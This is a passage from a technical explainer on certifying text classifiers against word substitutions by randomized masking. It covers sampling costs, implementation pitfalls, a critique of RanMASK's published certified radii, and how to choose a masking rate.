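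Masking also needs fewer copies than Gaussian noise because its radius has a ceiling. Cohen and colleagues' radius for Gaussian noise can grow without limit as p approaches 1, but it grows very slowly with the number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, they need about 100,000 copies to certify a radius of four times the noise level at 99.9% confidence. In the 43-word example, 84 unanimous copies are enough to certify six words at 95% confidence, the most that any base classifier could achieve.

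For the same reason, a tighter statistical bound would probably help masking little. Voráček shows that the Clopper-Pearson bound is more cautious than necessary, because a count can take only n + 1 values, and he gives a randomised version that no valid bound can beat. But the improvement is largest when p is close to 1, and it matters most for certificates whose radius can grow without limit.

The runner-up condition needs more copies because its several bounds share one error allowance. A simple approach divides the allowance equally. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces the number of bounds by grouping the less common labels together. With exact probabilities, the runner-up condition raised the radius of the news item with p = 0.86 from four words to five. With 5,000 copies and the allowance split four ways, the gap between the winner's lower limit and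 the runner-up's upper limit is about 0.79. A radius of five words requires 0.804, so the condition no longer certifies the fifth word, though it would with 100,000 copies.

### Reducing the cost

Computing a certificate takes thousands of model calls, while an ordinary classifier labels a text with one. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet image on a single graphics card, but only 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 copies. A defender can therefore measure certified radii offline on a test set and use fewer copies for everyday predictions, although this makes the votes noisier. Huang and colleagues report that CERT-ED runs three times as fast as RanMASK, presumably because deleting words gives the model shorter inputs than masking them.

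For some short texts, sampling is unnecessary. At a masking rate of 95%, a 43-word text keeps two visible words, and there are only 903 ways to choose them. Labelling all 903 copies gives p exactly and takes less than a fifth of the computation of RanMASK's 5,000 random draws. At 90% there are 123,410 copies, not many more than Cohen and colleagues sampled per image. This quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer or more words stay visible.

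The defender can also use fewer copies by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. A fixed batch doesn't allow this, because its confidence level holds only for one test at a size chosen in advance. Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously. In one version, a defender who only wants to know whether p exceeds 0.902, the threshold for five words, makes a series of imaginary bets. They start with one unit of money and, before each copy, bet on whether it will get label c, at odds that would be fair if p were exactly 0.902. If p were exactly 0.902, the chance of ever reaching 20 units would be at most 1 in 20. A defender who reaches 20 units by betting that the label will be common can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that p is above the threshold. If p is 0.95, a defender who knew this and bet accordingly would need around 190 copies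 on average. A real defender needs more, because they have to learn p along the way.

In Voráček's CIFAR-10 experiments, this method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether an image was certifiable at one preset radius, compared with 1,976 for an earlier method that tried successively larger batches. For a radius four times as large, the averages were 2,130 and 4,623. *RRISE* (2026) lists two other ways to save samples, spending fewer on easy inputs and reusing results from related classifiers, but both still require running the model on many noisy copies.

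Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the number of model calls much further by weakening the guarantee. They run the ordinary certificate on a few hundred unlabelled examples and use the results to set a threshold for a faster test. In deployment, this test adds noise to the input once and approves the prediction if the model's score is above the threshold. This takes 51 model calls per input instead of 2,000, including 50 to choose the label. But the 5% error limit now applies to the average over future inputs, so the test may wrongly approve more than 5% of a particular class or kind of text. The ordinary certificate limits the risk for each text separately.

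The quick test also certifies fewer inputs. On AG News, with CERT-ED as the full certificate, the quick test certified 70.7% of texts against one inserted word, while the full certificate covered 89.3%. For three insertions, the figures were 23.9% and 61.8%. These text experiments covered only insertions, so they don't show how the method would perform for masking and substitutions. A fallback version runs the full certificate whenever the quick test fails to certify an input. On ImageNet, this version recovered the lost coverage at a small radius but still needed 829 calls per image.

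### What the software must get right for text

The proof requires the two masked copies to be identical whenever every replaced word is hidden. This is easy to guarantee for fixed-size images, but an ordinary-looking implementation for text can break it in several ways.

The first danger is the choice of k. The original and altered texts must have the same distribution of masks, so k may depend on the number of words but not on which words they are. Zeng and colleagues' formula meets this condition. Masking fewer words when the classifier's confidence is low would violate it, and so would preferring to mask words to which a language model assigns low probability, because an attacker could then influence the masks. *AdaptDel* (2025) certifies a deletion rate that varies with the input, but this required a new and more complicated proof.

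BERT and similar models split unfamiliar words into sub-word pieces, so "football" might be one piece and "fo0tba1l" four. If the software splits the text first and then masks each piece, the hidden word leaves one [MASK] in the original and four in the attacked text, so the masked copies differ even though the replacement is hidden. Zeng and colleagues define masking on whole words, and Huang and colleagues split texts at white space for smoothing and apply the model's own splitting afterwards. The proof requires every hidden word to leave exactly one [MASK], however many pieces it had. It also requires a consistent definition of a word. If the software treats punctuation as separate words, "foot-ball" counts as more than one word and falls outside the guarantee, as "foot ball" does.

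The proof also requires care with truncation. Language models accept a limited number of pieces, and software usually cuts off the rest. If it truncates before masking, a replacement with many pieces can push other words off the end of the text, so one substitution changes several positions. Masking whole words first and truncating afterwards avoids this, because two identical masked copies remain identical after the same cut. Cutting every text to a fixed number of words before masking would also work.

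Finally, the base classifier must receive nothing from the text except the masked copy. Giving it the full text's character count, for example, would invalidate the proof, because that count depends on the hidden words. Correcting the spelling of each word separately before masking would be safe, but a corrector that uses context could let one replaced word change its neighbours.

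## Are the radii published for RanMASK worst-case guarantees?

Zeng and colleagues' main result for RanMASK is that more than half of the AG News test texts keep their correct label whichever five words an attacker replaces in each text. In SST2, a set of single sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, more than half keep their correct label whichever two words are replaced. Zeng and colleagues gave these figures in the 2021 preprint and repeated them in the abstract of the journal article.

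The radii published for RanMASK are not worst-case guarantees. RanMASK replaces the condition p − Δ > 1/2 with one that is easier to satisfy, which is right on average over randomly chosen positions but can fail when the attacker picks the most damaging ones. The printed procedure also returns the first word budget that fails this easier condition, instead of the last one that passes. Both points come from calculations using the paper's formulas, pseudocode and tables. They concern only how RanMASK computes its radii, and the standard bound still applies to the masking itself.

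### The easier condition

The standard proof makes two pessimistic assumptions about the copies that show a replaced word, namely that all of them had the right label before the attack and that none of them has it afterwards. Zeng and colleagues relax the first assumption. A copy that already had a wrong label can't cost the right label a vote, so they define

β = P( f(M(x, H)) = c, given that H meets S ),

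where S is again the set of attacked positions. In words, β is the share of copies with label c among those copies of the original text that show at least one attacked position. The attacker can take away only these votes, which gives

p_c(x) − p_c(x′) ≤ βΔ,

and label c is safe if p − βΔ > 1/2.

This inequality holds for any given S. It follows from the same equation as the standard bound, which amounts to setting β to 1. A smaller β makes the condition easier to meet, so more words can be certified.

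β depends on S, which the attacker chooses, so a guarantee against every attack needs the largest β over all sets of d positions. The definition allows β to equal 1, although the journal version describes it as "always positive and far less than 1 by its definition". For example, if the base classifier is right whenever a certain word is visible, β is 1 for an attack on that word.

Zeng and colleagues' explanation of β also seems to describe a different quantity. They observe that adversarial examples are fragile, and that a classifier often recovers the right label once masking hides some of the replaced words. That may well be true of the attacked text, but β is a property of the original text. If the classifier gets the right label on a masked copy of the attacked text that still shows a replacement, that copy counts towards the other term of the equation, which the proof sets to zero.

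### Why the estimate of β equals p

To estimate β, Zeng and colleagues drew 200 random sets of positions to stand for the attacked words. For each set, they drew 10,000 random masks, discarded those that hid every chosen position, and measured how often the base classifier gave label c to the remaining masked copies of the text. Their estimate of β was the average of these frequencies over the 200 sets.

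They then compared this average with p using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ that is zero when they are identical. On AG News it stayed below 2.5 × 10^-5 at every masking rate they tried. The journal version adds a similar result for SST2, with a limit of 1.75 × 10^-5. They concluded that p could stand in for β, which turns the condition into

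p − pΔ > 1/2.

However, the average of β over random sets of d positions is exactly p for every text and every base classifier. Say that a set touches a masked copy if it includes at least one of the copy's k visible words. For every copy, the share of sets that touch it is Δ. If we pool the copies that each set touches, every copy therefore appears equally often, and the share of the pool with label c is p. Each set also touches the same number of copies, so this share equals the average of β over the sets.

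The measured divergence is therefore just sampling noise. The average β already equals p when a single word is replaced, whereas Zeng and colleagues expected β to approach p as the number of replaced words grows, because more copies then show at least one of them. Replacing more words reduces the noise, since more of the 10,000 copies pass the filter. In the 43-word example, about 930 copies show one given position and about 6,700 show at least one of ten. This presumably explains why the journal version reports small divergences "when the number of perturbed words is large enough".

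The experiment would have given the same result for a classifier that relied entirely on one word, so it provides no evidence about an attacker who looks for that word. According to Zeng and colleagues, typical attack programs first find the most vulnerable position in a text and then change the word there. The largest of the 200 values would have been more informative than the average, but still not a proof, because a 43-word text has 962,598 sets of five positions and a random sample of 200 has only about a 1 in 4,800 chance of including the worst one.

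### A counterexample with ten words

The modified condition can fail, for example, on a ten-word review whose first word is "superb". Suppose each masked copy leaves two words visible. Nine of the 45 possible copies then show "superb". The base classifier labels all nine positive, along with 21 of the other 36, so positive gets 30 of the 45 votes.

Here p is 30/45, or 0.667, and Δ for one replaced word is 9/45, or 0.2. The two conditions disagree about whether one word can be certified:

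- RanMASK's condition gives 0.667 − 0.667 × 0.2 = 0.533, which is above one half, so it certifies one word.
- The standard condition gives 0.667 − 0.2 = 0.467, which is below one half, so it refuses.

Suppose an attacker replaces "superb" with "dreadful", and the base classifier gives a negative label to the nine copies that show the new word. Positive now has 21 votes and negative has 24. This one substitution changes the smoothed label, although RanMASK's condition had certified the text against any single substitution. Sampling error did not cause the change, because the calculation uses all 45 copies.

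In this example β is 1 for the first word and averages about 0.63 for the other nine, so its average over all ten is 0.667, which equals p. If the remaining positive votes are spread evenly, replacing any one of the other nine words still leaves at least 24 votes for positive, which is a majority. Choosing a position at random would therefore miss the vulnerable first word nine times out of ten.

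The classifier in the example is plausible. Zeng and colleagues note that the sentiment of a text often depends on a few words, and they discuss a text whose only positive word is "love". The journal version's condition that changes be imperceptible doesn't fix the certificate, because the attacker can still choose the position. Writing "supe7b" could do as much damage as writing "dreadful" if the classifier doesn't recognise the misspelling.

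The same failure can occur at the length and masking rate of the AG News experiments. Suppose p is 0.85 for a 43-word text with four visible words, so that about 104,900 of the 123,410 masked copies have the right label. RanMASK's condition certifies the text against five word substitutions, because 0.85 × 0.598 is 0.508, which is above 0.5. But if all 49,595 copies that show at least one of five particular words have the right label, an attacker who replaces those five words can reduce the right label's votes to about 55,300, or 45% of the total. If all the other copies then have the same wrong label, that label wins.

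### How much easier is the condition?

RanMASK's condition is equivalent to p > 0.5/(1 − Δ), while the standard condition is p > 0.5 + Δ. The thresholds below are for the 43-word text with four visible words.

| Word budget d | Standard: p must exceed | RanMASK: p must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.593 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.679 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 0.759 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.834 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.902 | 0.836 |
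| 6 | 0.965 | 0.934 |
| 7 | impossible | impossible |

A text whose p falls between the two thresholds in a table row gets a certificate that the standard proof doesn't support. For most values of p, using p in place of β adds at most one word to the radius. In two narrow ranges, such as 0.750 to 0.759, it adds two. When p is very close to 1, the replacement hardly matters, because β can't exceed 1 and so can't be much larger than p.

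Comparing p with the runner-up's probability would justify some of these extra words on AG News, but not all. With four topics, the runner-up condition for five words needs p above 0.853 even if the other three topics share the remaining votes equally, while RanMASK's condition needs p above only 0.836. On SST2, which has two labels, the runner-up condition justifies none of the extra words.

The paper leaves little doubt that RanMASK's radii depend on this substitution. Its certification procedure sets β to the observed share of votes for the correct label. The journal version also works out thresholds for very short texts. For a five-word text with one replaced word, Zeng and colleagues require p above 0.62 if one word is visible and above 0.83 if two are. These match p − pΔ > 1/2, whereas the standard condition would require 0.70 and 0.90. (Their figure for a three-word text, 0.83, is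 the standard condition's value. Their own condition would give 0.75.)

### The loop returns one word too many

The preprint's certification procedure tests budgets one after another, as the standard procedure does, but it returns the first budget that fails the condition instead of the one before it. The accompanying text describes the same rule.

A text that passes at zero words and fails at one should have a radius of 0, but this procedure gives it 1. Passing at zero words requires only that the label probably has more than half of the vote on the unattacked text.

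To see both problems together, suppose 3,900 of 5,000 copies of the 43-word news item get the correct label. The observed share is 0.78, and the lower limit on p at 95% confidence is about 0.770. RanMASK subtracts 0.78Δ from this limit, while the standard condition subtracts Δ.

| Word budget d | RanMASK's condition | Standard condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
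| 4 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

RanMASK's condition holds for up to four words and fails at five, so the printed procedure returns five. With the loop corrected, it would return four, while the standard condition supports three. Under the printed procedure, a text needs only about 77% of the votes to count as certified for five words, whereas the standard condition requires 90.9% with the same number of copies.

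### The published medians and the ceiling

Many of the published medians are larger than any base classifier could achieve, which suggests that the actual program returned the first failing budget, as the pseudocode does. The pseudocode alone wouldn't establish this, because the preprint links to separately released code that might not contain the same slip.

A certificate for even one word requires a masking rate above 50%, also under RanMASK's condition. Since p can't exceed 1, p − pΔ can't exceed 1 − Δ, so Δ must be below one half. The next table compares the medians Zeng and colleagues report with the ceilings for a 43-word news item and a 19-word film sentence.

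| Masking rate | AG News: ceiling, 43 words | AG News: reported median | SST2: ceiling, 19 words | SST2: reported median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| 30% | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 65% | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| 70% | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 75% | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 85% | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 5 | none |
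| 95% | 12 | 5 | – | – |

(At 50%, the ceiling depends on whether the software rounds half a word up or down. The SST2 classifier masked at 90% was right on fewer than half of the sentences, so it has no median radius.)

The maximum radius varies slightly with the length of the text, because the number of visible words must be a whole number, but this can't explain the discrepancy. At masking rates of 20% to 40%, no text of any length can have a radius of 1. All AG News test texts have more than ten words, and for texts that long, a radius of 2 is impossible at 60% and 65%, and a radius of 3 is impossible at 75%. At 70%, a radius of 2 is possible only for a few lengths, such as 28 words.

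Substituting p for β can't explain these figures either, since it doesn't raise the ceiling. A loop that returns the first failing budget does explain them, because at low masking rates it would give nearly every correctly classified text a radius of 1. The median certified rate in the published SST2 results also fits this. A text's certified rate is its radius divided by its length, and the median is 5.26%, or one word in 19, at masking rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. If every correctly classified sentence has a radius of 1, its rate depends only on its length, so the median stays the same as long as the accuracy barely changes.

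Zeng and colleagues did not correct this in the journal version, which appeared two years after the preprint. It has the same loop and medians, and it sets β in the same way. They also note there that a two-word text with one word masked can't be certified, because even a perfect classifier would fail the condition. This should have raised doubts about the tables, since Δ is exactly one half in that case and larger at masking rates of 20% to 40%.

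### What the radii might be instead

An exact correction requires the vote share of every text, which the published tables don't include. A rough estimate is possible if the program followed the printed loop. In that case, the reported median of five words on AG News at 90% masking means that at least half of the texts passed the modified condition at four words and fewer than half passed it at five. A 43-word text needs about 77% of the votes to pass at four words and about 85% to pass at five. The standard condition would certify three words over most of that range, so the true median is probably about three.

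Correcting the loop lowers the reported median radius for SST2 at 80% masking from two words to one. The standard condition might not support even a radius of one. For a 19-word sentence with four visible words, certifying against a single replaced word requires p above 0.711 under the standard condition, but only above 0.633 under RanMASK's.

Huang and colleagues provide a separate check, because they trained and certified RanMASK themselves as a baseline for CERT-ED. On AG News they obtained median radii of 2, 4 and 4 words at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%. Each is one lower than the original medians of 3, 5 and 5, as one would expect if they had corrected the loop and changed nothing else. All of their RanMASK medians, on AG News and four other datasets, are within the ceiling.

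That doesn't settle which condition they used, and they don't specify β in their description of the experiments. The standard condition could produce the same radii if their base classifier was somewhat better than the original, and they allowed up to 200 passes through the training data, compared with 20 in the original. They also used the whole test set instead of 1,000 examples, and counted about 38 words per news item instead of 43.

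The results for the other four datasets are weak evidence for the standard condition. CERT-ED's own certificate doesn't involve β, and RanMASK's median radius exceeds CERT-ED's in only one of twelve comparisons. The easier condition would often have added a word to RanMASK's radius. But four of the comparisons are at the ceiling, where the choice of condition makes no difference, and the two methods' base classifiers may differ in accuracy.

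The correction also affects a claim about the size of the guarantee. Zeng and colleagues compare their five words, 11.6% of an average AG News text, with the eight pixels that Levine and Feizi certified on MNIST, only 1.0% of an image. Most of the difference comes from input length, though Zeng and colleagues credit it to the tighter bound from β. The ceiling depends mainly on the masking rate, so a similar number of changes is a larger share of a shorter input. With 45 pixels visible, the ceiling on MNIST is 11 pixels, fairly close to Levine and Feizi's eight.

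A defender who already has the votes can correct a RanMASK radius without running the model again, by subtracting Δ instead of pΔ and returning the last budget that passes. They could also use β soundly by checking, for each set of positions, what share of the sampled copies have the right label and mask all of those positions. If this share is above one half for every set, with enough allowance for sampling error, no attack within the budget can change the label. In the ten-word example, only 21 of the 45 copies have the right label and mask the first word, so the defender would not issue the certificate.

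For one replaced word in a 43-word text, the check covers only 43 sets. For five words, it covers 962,598, and its error allowance has to cover all of them at once. With 5,000 copies, that allowance is nearly four percentage points, while the allowance for the lower limit on p is about half a point when 95% of the copies agree. The extra allowance could easily cancel the gain from β.

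## How much accuracy does heavier masking cost, and which rate is best?

Raising the masking rate has two opposing effects on the certified radius. A replaced word is less likely to be visible, so Δ falls for every word budget and the same vote share certifies more words. But the base classifier also sees fewer words, so it misclassifies more masked copies and p usually falls.

The two effects are easiest to compare when the defender masks each word independently with probability ρ. Δ is then 1 − ρ^d, and the condition p − Δ > 1/2 becomes

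ρ^d > 1.5 − p.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln ρ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

d < ln(1.5 − p)/ln ρ.

The certified radius is the largest whole number below the right-hand side. If p is one half or less, there is no certificate.

| Masking rate ρ | Top-class probability p | ln(1.5 − p)/ln ρ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.95 | 2.68 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 4.85 | 4 |
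| 95% | 0.80 | 6.95 | 6 |
| 95% | 0.65 | 3.17 | 3 |

In the first three rows, p drops from 0.95 to 0.80, yet the radius triples. In the last row, p has dropped too far, and the defender would do better with 90% masking and p at 0.90. p can fall a long way before heavier masking stops helping, since certifying four words requires p above 0.844 at a masking rate of 90% but only above 0.686 at 95%. If p did not fall at all, halving the share of visible words would roughly double the radius. The best rate therefore depends on how quickly p falls as masking increases, which can only be measured by training classifiers at several rates.

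### The peak in the image experiments

Levine and Feizi ran the most detailed sweep, training and certifying MNIST classifiers with between 5 and 100 of the 784 pixels visible. The last column below is the ceiling, the largest radius any base classifier could reach with that many visible pixels.

| Visible pixels | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
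| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| 40 | 96.3% | 8 | 13 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| 80 | 98.4% | 5 | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |

The median radius peaks at 40 to 45 visible pixels. With ten visible pixels, the ceiling is 52 but the median radius is zero, because the classifier labels only about half of the copies of a typical image correctly. With 100, it labels nearly every copy correctly, and the median radius is four pixels, one below the ceiling. Certifying a fifth pixel would require p above 0.995.

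Accuracy rises as more pixels are kept, both before and after this peak, so masking more heavily than the peak rate makes little sense. Keeping 30 pixels gives a median radius of 7 and an accuracy of 94.7%, while keeping 60 gives the same radius and 97.8% accuracy. Masking more lightly than the peak rate involves a tradeoff, because it raises accuracy but reduces the median radius.

CIFAR-10 shows the same pattern, with a larger loss of accuracy. The median radius peaks at 7 with 50 to 75 of 1,024 pixels visible, where accuracy is 74% to 78%, compared with 93% for an unprotected network. On ImageNet, the median radius was 0, 16 and 11 with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 visible pixels. Among correctly classified images, it was 63, 33 and 16, so it rose with every increase in masking. The overall median peaks because of the images that the heavily masked classifier gets wrong, or labels correctly with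 too small a share of the vote. The best rate therefore depends on how many inputs the guarantee has to cover.

### Topic and sentiment

Zeng and colleagues ran similar sweeps for text. The doubts about RanMASK's radii do not affect its accuracies, which come from a plain vote.

| Masking rate | AG News accuracy (topic) | SST2 accuracy (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | 92.4% |
| 30% | – | 92.4% |
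| 40% | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| 50% | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| 60% | 95.7% | 84.3% |
| 70% | 94.5% | 83.3% |
| 80% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 49.6% |
| 95% | 85.8% | – |

Each figure comes from 1,000 test texts, so a difference of about one percentage point may be due to chance. The same type of model without masking scored about 94% on both datasets. Masking 90% of the words in a news item lowers accuracy by only a few points. Masking 80% of the words in a film-review sentence lowers it by about 13 points, and at 90% the classifier does no better than random guessing.

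A text usually contains more clues to its topic than to its sentiment. A report on a football match may mention a team, a score, a coach and a league, and any of these reveals the topic. The sentiment of a sentence often depends on one or two words. Masking a 19-word sentence at 90% leaves two words visible, so a single decisive word appears in only about one masked copy in ten.

A simplified model shows how this affects the certificate. Suppose a 43-word news item contains some topic words, and any copy showing at least one of them gets the right label. Assume also that a quarter of the other copies get the right label by chance, since there are four topics. The table compares items with 16 and four topic words, using the condition p − Δ > 1/2.

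| Visible words | p with 16 topic words | Radius | p with 4 topic words | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 1 | 0.320 | none |
| 3 | 0.822 | 5 | 0.445 | none |
| 8 | 0.989 | 3 | 0.682 | 0 |
| 13 | above 0.999 | 1 | 0.833 | 1 |

The item with many topic words reaches its largest certified radius, five substitutions, with only three words visible. The item with few topic words reaches a radius of at most one, and only with at least nine words visible. Having fewer topic words lowers the largest radius that can be certified and requires lighter masking to reach it.

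Suppose there are two labels, and a copy with no visible sentiment words is equally likely to get either. If the text has m sentiment words, p is then 1/2 + Δ(m)/2, where Δ(m) is the chance that a copy shows at least one of them. Certifying the text against d substitutions requires Δ(m) to exceed 2Δ(d). The chance of showing at least one of 2d words is at most twice the chance of showing at least one of d, so m must be more than 2d. In this model, a sentence with one or two sentiment words can't be certified against even one substitution, whatever the masking rate.

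Heavy masking also makes it hard to classify sentences correctly when they differ in a single decisive word. Replacing "worthwhile" with "worthless" can change the share of positive votes by at most 1 − ρ, which is 20 percentage points at 80% masking. A classifier that labels both versions correctly therefore can't give the correct label more than 60% of the vote in both cases. At 95% masking the limit is 52.5%, and a small error by the base classifier is enough to make it misclassify one of them.

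Zeng and colleagues explain the SST2 results with the text whose only positive word is "love". Once the masking rate passes 50%, most copies no longer contain the word, which fits the drop in accuracy from 89.3% to 84.3% between rates of 50% and 60%. But most sentences must contain more than one clue, because accuracy was still 81.4% at 80% masking. At that rate, a given word in a 19-word sentence is visible in 21% of the copies. If every sentence relied on one word, the label that the classifier gives to neutral words would nearly always win, and accuracy would be close to 50%.

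### RanMASK on longer texts

AG News items and SST2 sentences are both short. Huang and colleagues retrained RanMASK on five datasets, four of them with texts of more than 200 words on average. Spam-assassin is a collection of emails for testing spam filters, and LUN and SatNews are collections of reliable and unreliable news articles. Each cell gives the clean accuracy, then the median certified radius and the ceiling for a text of average length. (Rounding the number of visible words can move the ceiling by one.)

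| Dataset | Average words | No masking | 80% masking | 90% masking | 95% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 of 2 | 92.4%, 4 of 5 | 88.9%, 4 of 10 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 90.2%, 1 of 3 | 86.9%, 2 of 6 | 50.0%, 2 of 12 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.9%, 3 of 3 | 97.7%, 6 of 6 | 96.1%, 11 of 13 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 98.7%, 3 of 3 | 97.9%, 6 of 6 | 95.6%, 10 of 13 |
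| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 93.1%, 2 of 3 | 92.1%, 4 of 6 | 90.1%, 7 of 13 |

IMDB reviews and Spam-assassin emails have almost the same average length, and masking 90% of the words leaves about 23 visible in either. This lowers accuracy by 0.4 percentage points on the emails and 6.6 points on the reviews. The median radius reaches the ceiling of six on the emails but is two on the reviews. The task clearly matters more than the length here. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily sentiment changes with small details, such as a name or the presence of "not", whereas the signs of unreliable news are usually spread over the whole article. The loss is larger still on a harder sentiment task, in which the classifier has to sort Yelp reviews into five ratings. *AdaptDel* reports 57.2% accuracy for RanMASK at 90% masking on this task and 69.3% without masking.

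On AG News, the two effects cancel out. Raising the masking rate from 90% to 95% doubles the ceiling from five words to ten, but the median radius stays at four. If Huang and colleagues used the standard condition, a typical item had p of at least 0.87 with four visible words and only 0.70 to 0.75 with two. The heavier rate lowers accuracy by another 3.6 points. For the emails and the two sets of news articles, the same increase in masking lowers accuracy by 1.6 to 2.3 points and adds three to five words to the median radius.

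On emails and LUN articles, the radii at 80% and 90% masking are at the ceiling, so the masking rate, rather than the base classifier, limits the certificate. Huang and colleagues tried a heavier rate with CERT-ED, their word-deletion method. Deleting 99% of the words left about two words of an average email and raised the median radius to 25, at 84.2% accuracy. On SatNews, it left about four words and gave a radius of 16 at 85.8%. On AG News, accuracy fell to 25.1%, about what guessing among four topics would give, as expected when about two thirds of the copies of a 38-word item are empty.

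### When training fails

RanMASK's result on IMDB at 95% masking is a failure of a different kind. An accuracy of exactly 50.0% is what a classifier gets by giving every review the same label, since half of the reviews are positive. (The median radius of two means nothing in this case. Such a classifier has unanimous votes, so half of the reviews get large radii, the other half get none, and the median falls at the boundary.)

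The visible words did carry enough information. CERT-ED deleted words at the same rate, leaving about as many visible, and reached 85.6% accuracy. Even with 99% of the words deleted, it classified 68.0% of reviews correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that long masked texts may confuse the model with too many [MASK] symbols, here about 219 for every 12 visible words.

SST2 at 90% masking looks similar. Accuracy fell from 81.4% with four visible words to 49.6% with two, which seems too abrupt for a gradual loss of information. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training a classifier on so few words is hard or even impossible, because nearly all masked copies hide the sentiment. But a different training schedule might well do better, such as one that starts with light masking and increases it. Chance-level accuracy at one masking rate is therefore weak evidence that the rate is too high for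 the task.

Training on masked copies is still necessary, because a model trained only on whole texts hasn't learned to classify a text from four words and 39 gaps. At every training step, Zeng and colleagues mask a new random selection of words at the rate they will use later. BERT and its close relative RoBERTa have an advantage because their pretraining taught them to infer hidden words from the surrounding ones. This presumably helps less at high masking rates, since BERT's pretraining hid only around 15% of the text, leaving far more context. Changing the masks at each step doesn't prevent overfitting. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 classifier with 75 visible pixels labelled 99.3% of masked training images correctly but only 74.1% of masked test images, although it never received a complete image.

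### Does a longer text tolerate heavier masking?

Within AG News, masking lowers accuracy less on longer texts, as one would expect, because more words stay visible in a longer text at the same masking rate. Huang and colleagues split the test items into quarters by length, and 90% masking lowered accuracy by 2.8 points in the shortest quarter (27 words on average) and 1.9 in the longest (51 words). The certificate sizes they report imply a median radius of three words in the two shorter quarters and four in the two longer ones.

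On IMDB, by contrast, longer reviews lost more accuracy. Masking lowered accuracy by 5.2 points in the shortest quarter of reviews (92 words on average) and by 7.6 points in the longest (461 words). Deleting words at the same rate lowered it by only 2.2 points in the longest quarter. The many [MASK] symbols may again be the reason. Another possible reason is that RoBERTa's input is limited to about 500 word pieces, so the end of a very long masked review is cut off, while deletion shortens the review enough to fit. Longer texts can probably tolerate heavier masking only if the model can handle the masked input.

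### Choosing a rate for a required radius

A defender who needs a guarantee against d substitutions can use the formula to choose a masking rate ρ. A certificate is possible only if ρ exceeds 0.5^(1/d), but at that rate p would have to be 1. A more realistic p gives ρ = (1.5 − p)^(1/d).

| Required radius | Lowest possible rate | Rate if p just above 0.9 must suffice | Rate if p just above 0.8 must suffice |
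|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 3 words | 79% | 84% | 89% |
| 5 words | 87% | 90% | 93% |
| 10 words | 93% | 95% | 97% |

The defender then trains a classifier at a few of these candidate rates and measures each one's certified accuracy at d on validation texts, which is the share of texts classified correctly with a certified radius of at least d. This is more useful than the median radius because it counts the texts that meet the requirement. If two rates have similar certified accuracy, the lower rate will usually have better clean accuracy. The final figures should come from separate test texts, since the validation score of the best rate is likely to be slightly too high when it was chosen from several.

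If no rate gives acceptable certified accuracy at d, as may happen with short sentiment texts, the defender has to accept a smaller radius or do without a certificate. Zeng and colleagues in effect did without one when they tested RanMASK against attacks on SST2. They chose a rate of 30% for its clean accuracy, and at that rate no text can be certified against even one substitution. Such light masking may still stop some real attacks, an effect measured by robust accuracy.

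### Letting the rate depend on the text

A single rate for all texts is a compromise, because a rate that suits an average review may be too light for a long one. *AdaptDel* proposes a deletion rate that increases with length:

rate = max(lowest rate, 1 − K/h),

where K is about the number of words that the lowest rate would leave of an average text. On Yelp, with an average of 134 words and a lowest rate of 90%, K is 13. A review of average length or less loses 90% of its words, and a 400-word review loses 96.75%, so that about 13 words remain in both the average review and the long one.

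A second version finds how many words to keep by experiment. It groups the training texts by length and searches, within each group, for the number that gives the largest certified radius while keeping certified accuracy above a chosen threshold, such as 75%. To avoid training a model for every candidate number, the researchers trained one base classifier on texts with deletion rates drawn at random between 70% and 99%, and used it for all groups. Training one classifier this way could also save work when choosing a single rate.

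*AdaptDel* reports that the two versions raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average across four datasets, with little loss of clean accuracy, but the gains varied widely. On Yelp, CERT-ED with a fixed 90% deletion rate had a mean radius of 0.75 edits and an accuracy of 58.6%. The first version raised the radius to 0.99 but lowered accuracy to 57.0%, while the second raised the radius only to 0.77. Most of the improvement on Yelp was in the longest quarter of the reviews.

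These experiments used deletion, but setting the rate by text length is easier with masking, because substitutions don't change the length and so no new proof is needed. Showing only 12 words of a 385-word article would raise the ceiling on the certified radius to 21 words, from six at 90% masking. Whether the radius itself would grow depends on the base classifier, and the failure on IMDB at 95% suggests that training it could be the main difficulty.

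A rate that depends on the words in the text would be more flexible, since it would allow light masking for a film review and heavy masking for a spam email, but the ordinary certificate doesn't allow it. *AdaptDel* gives a bound that covers such rates for deleting words instead of masking them, but using it requires checking every text within the radius, which is impractical even for a short news item.

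## Should the masked copies vote, or should their scores be averaged?

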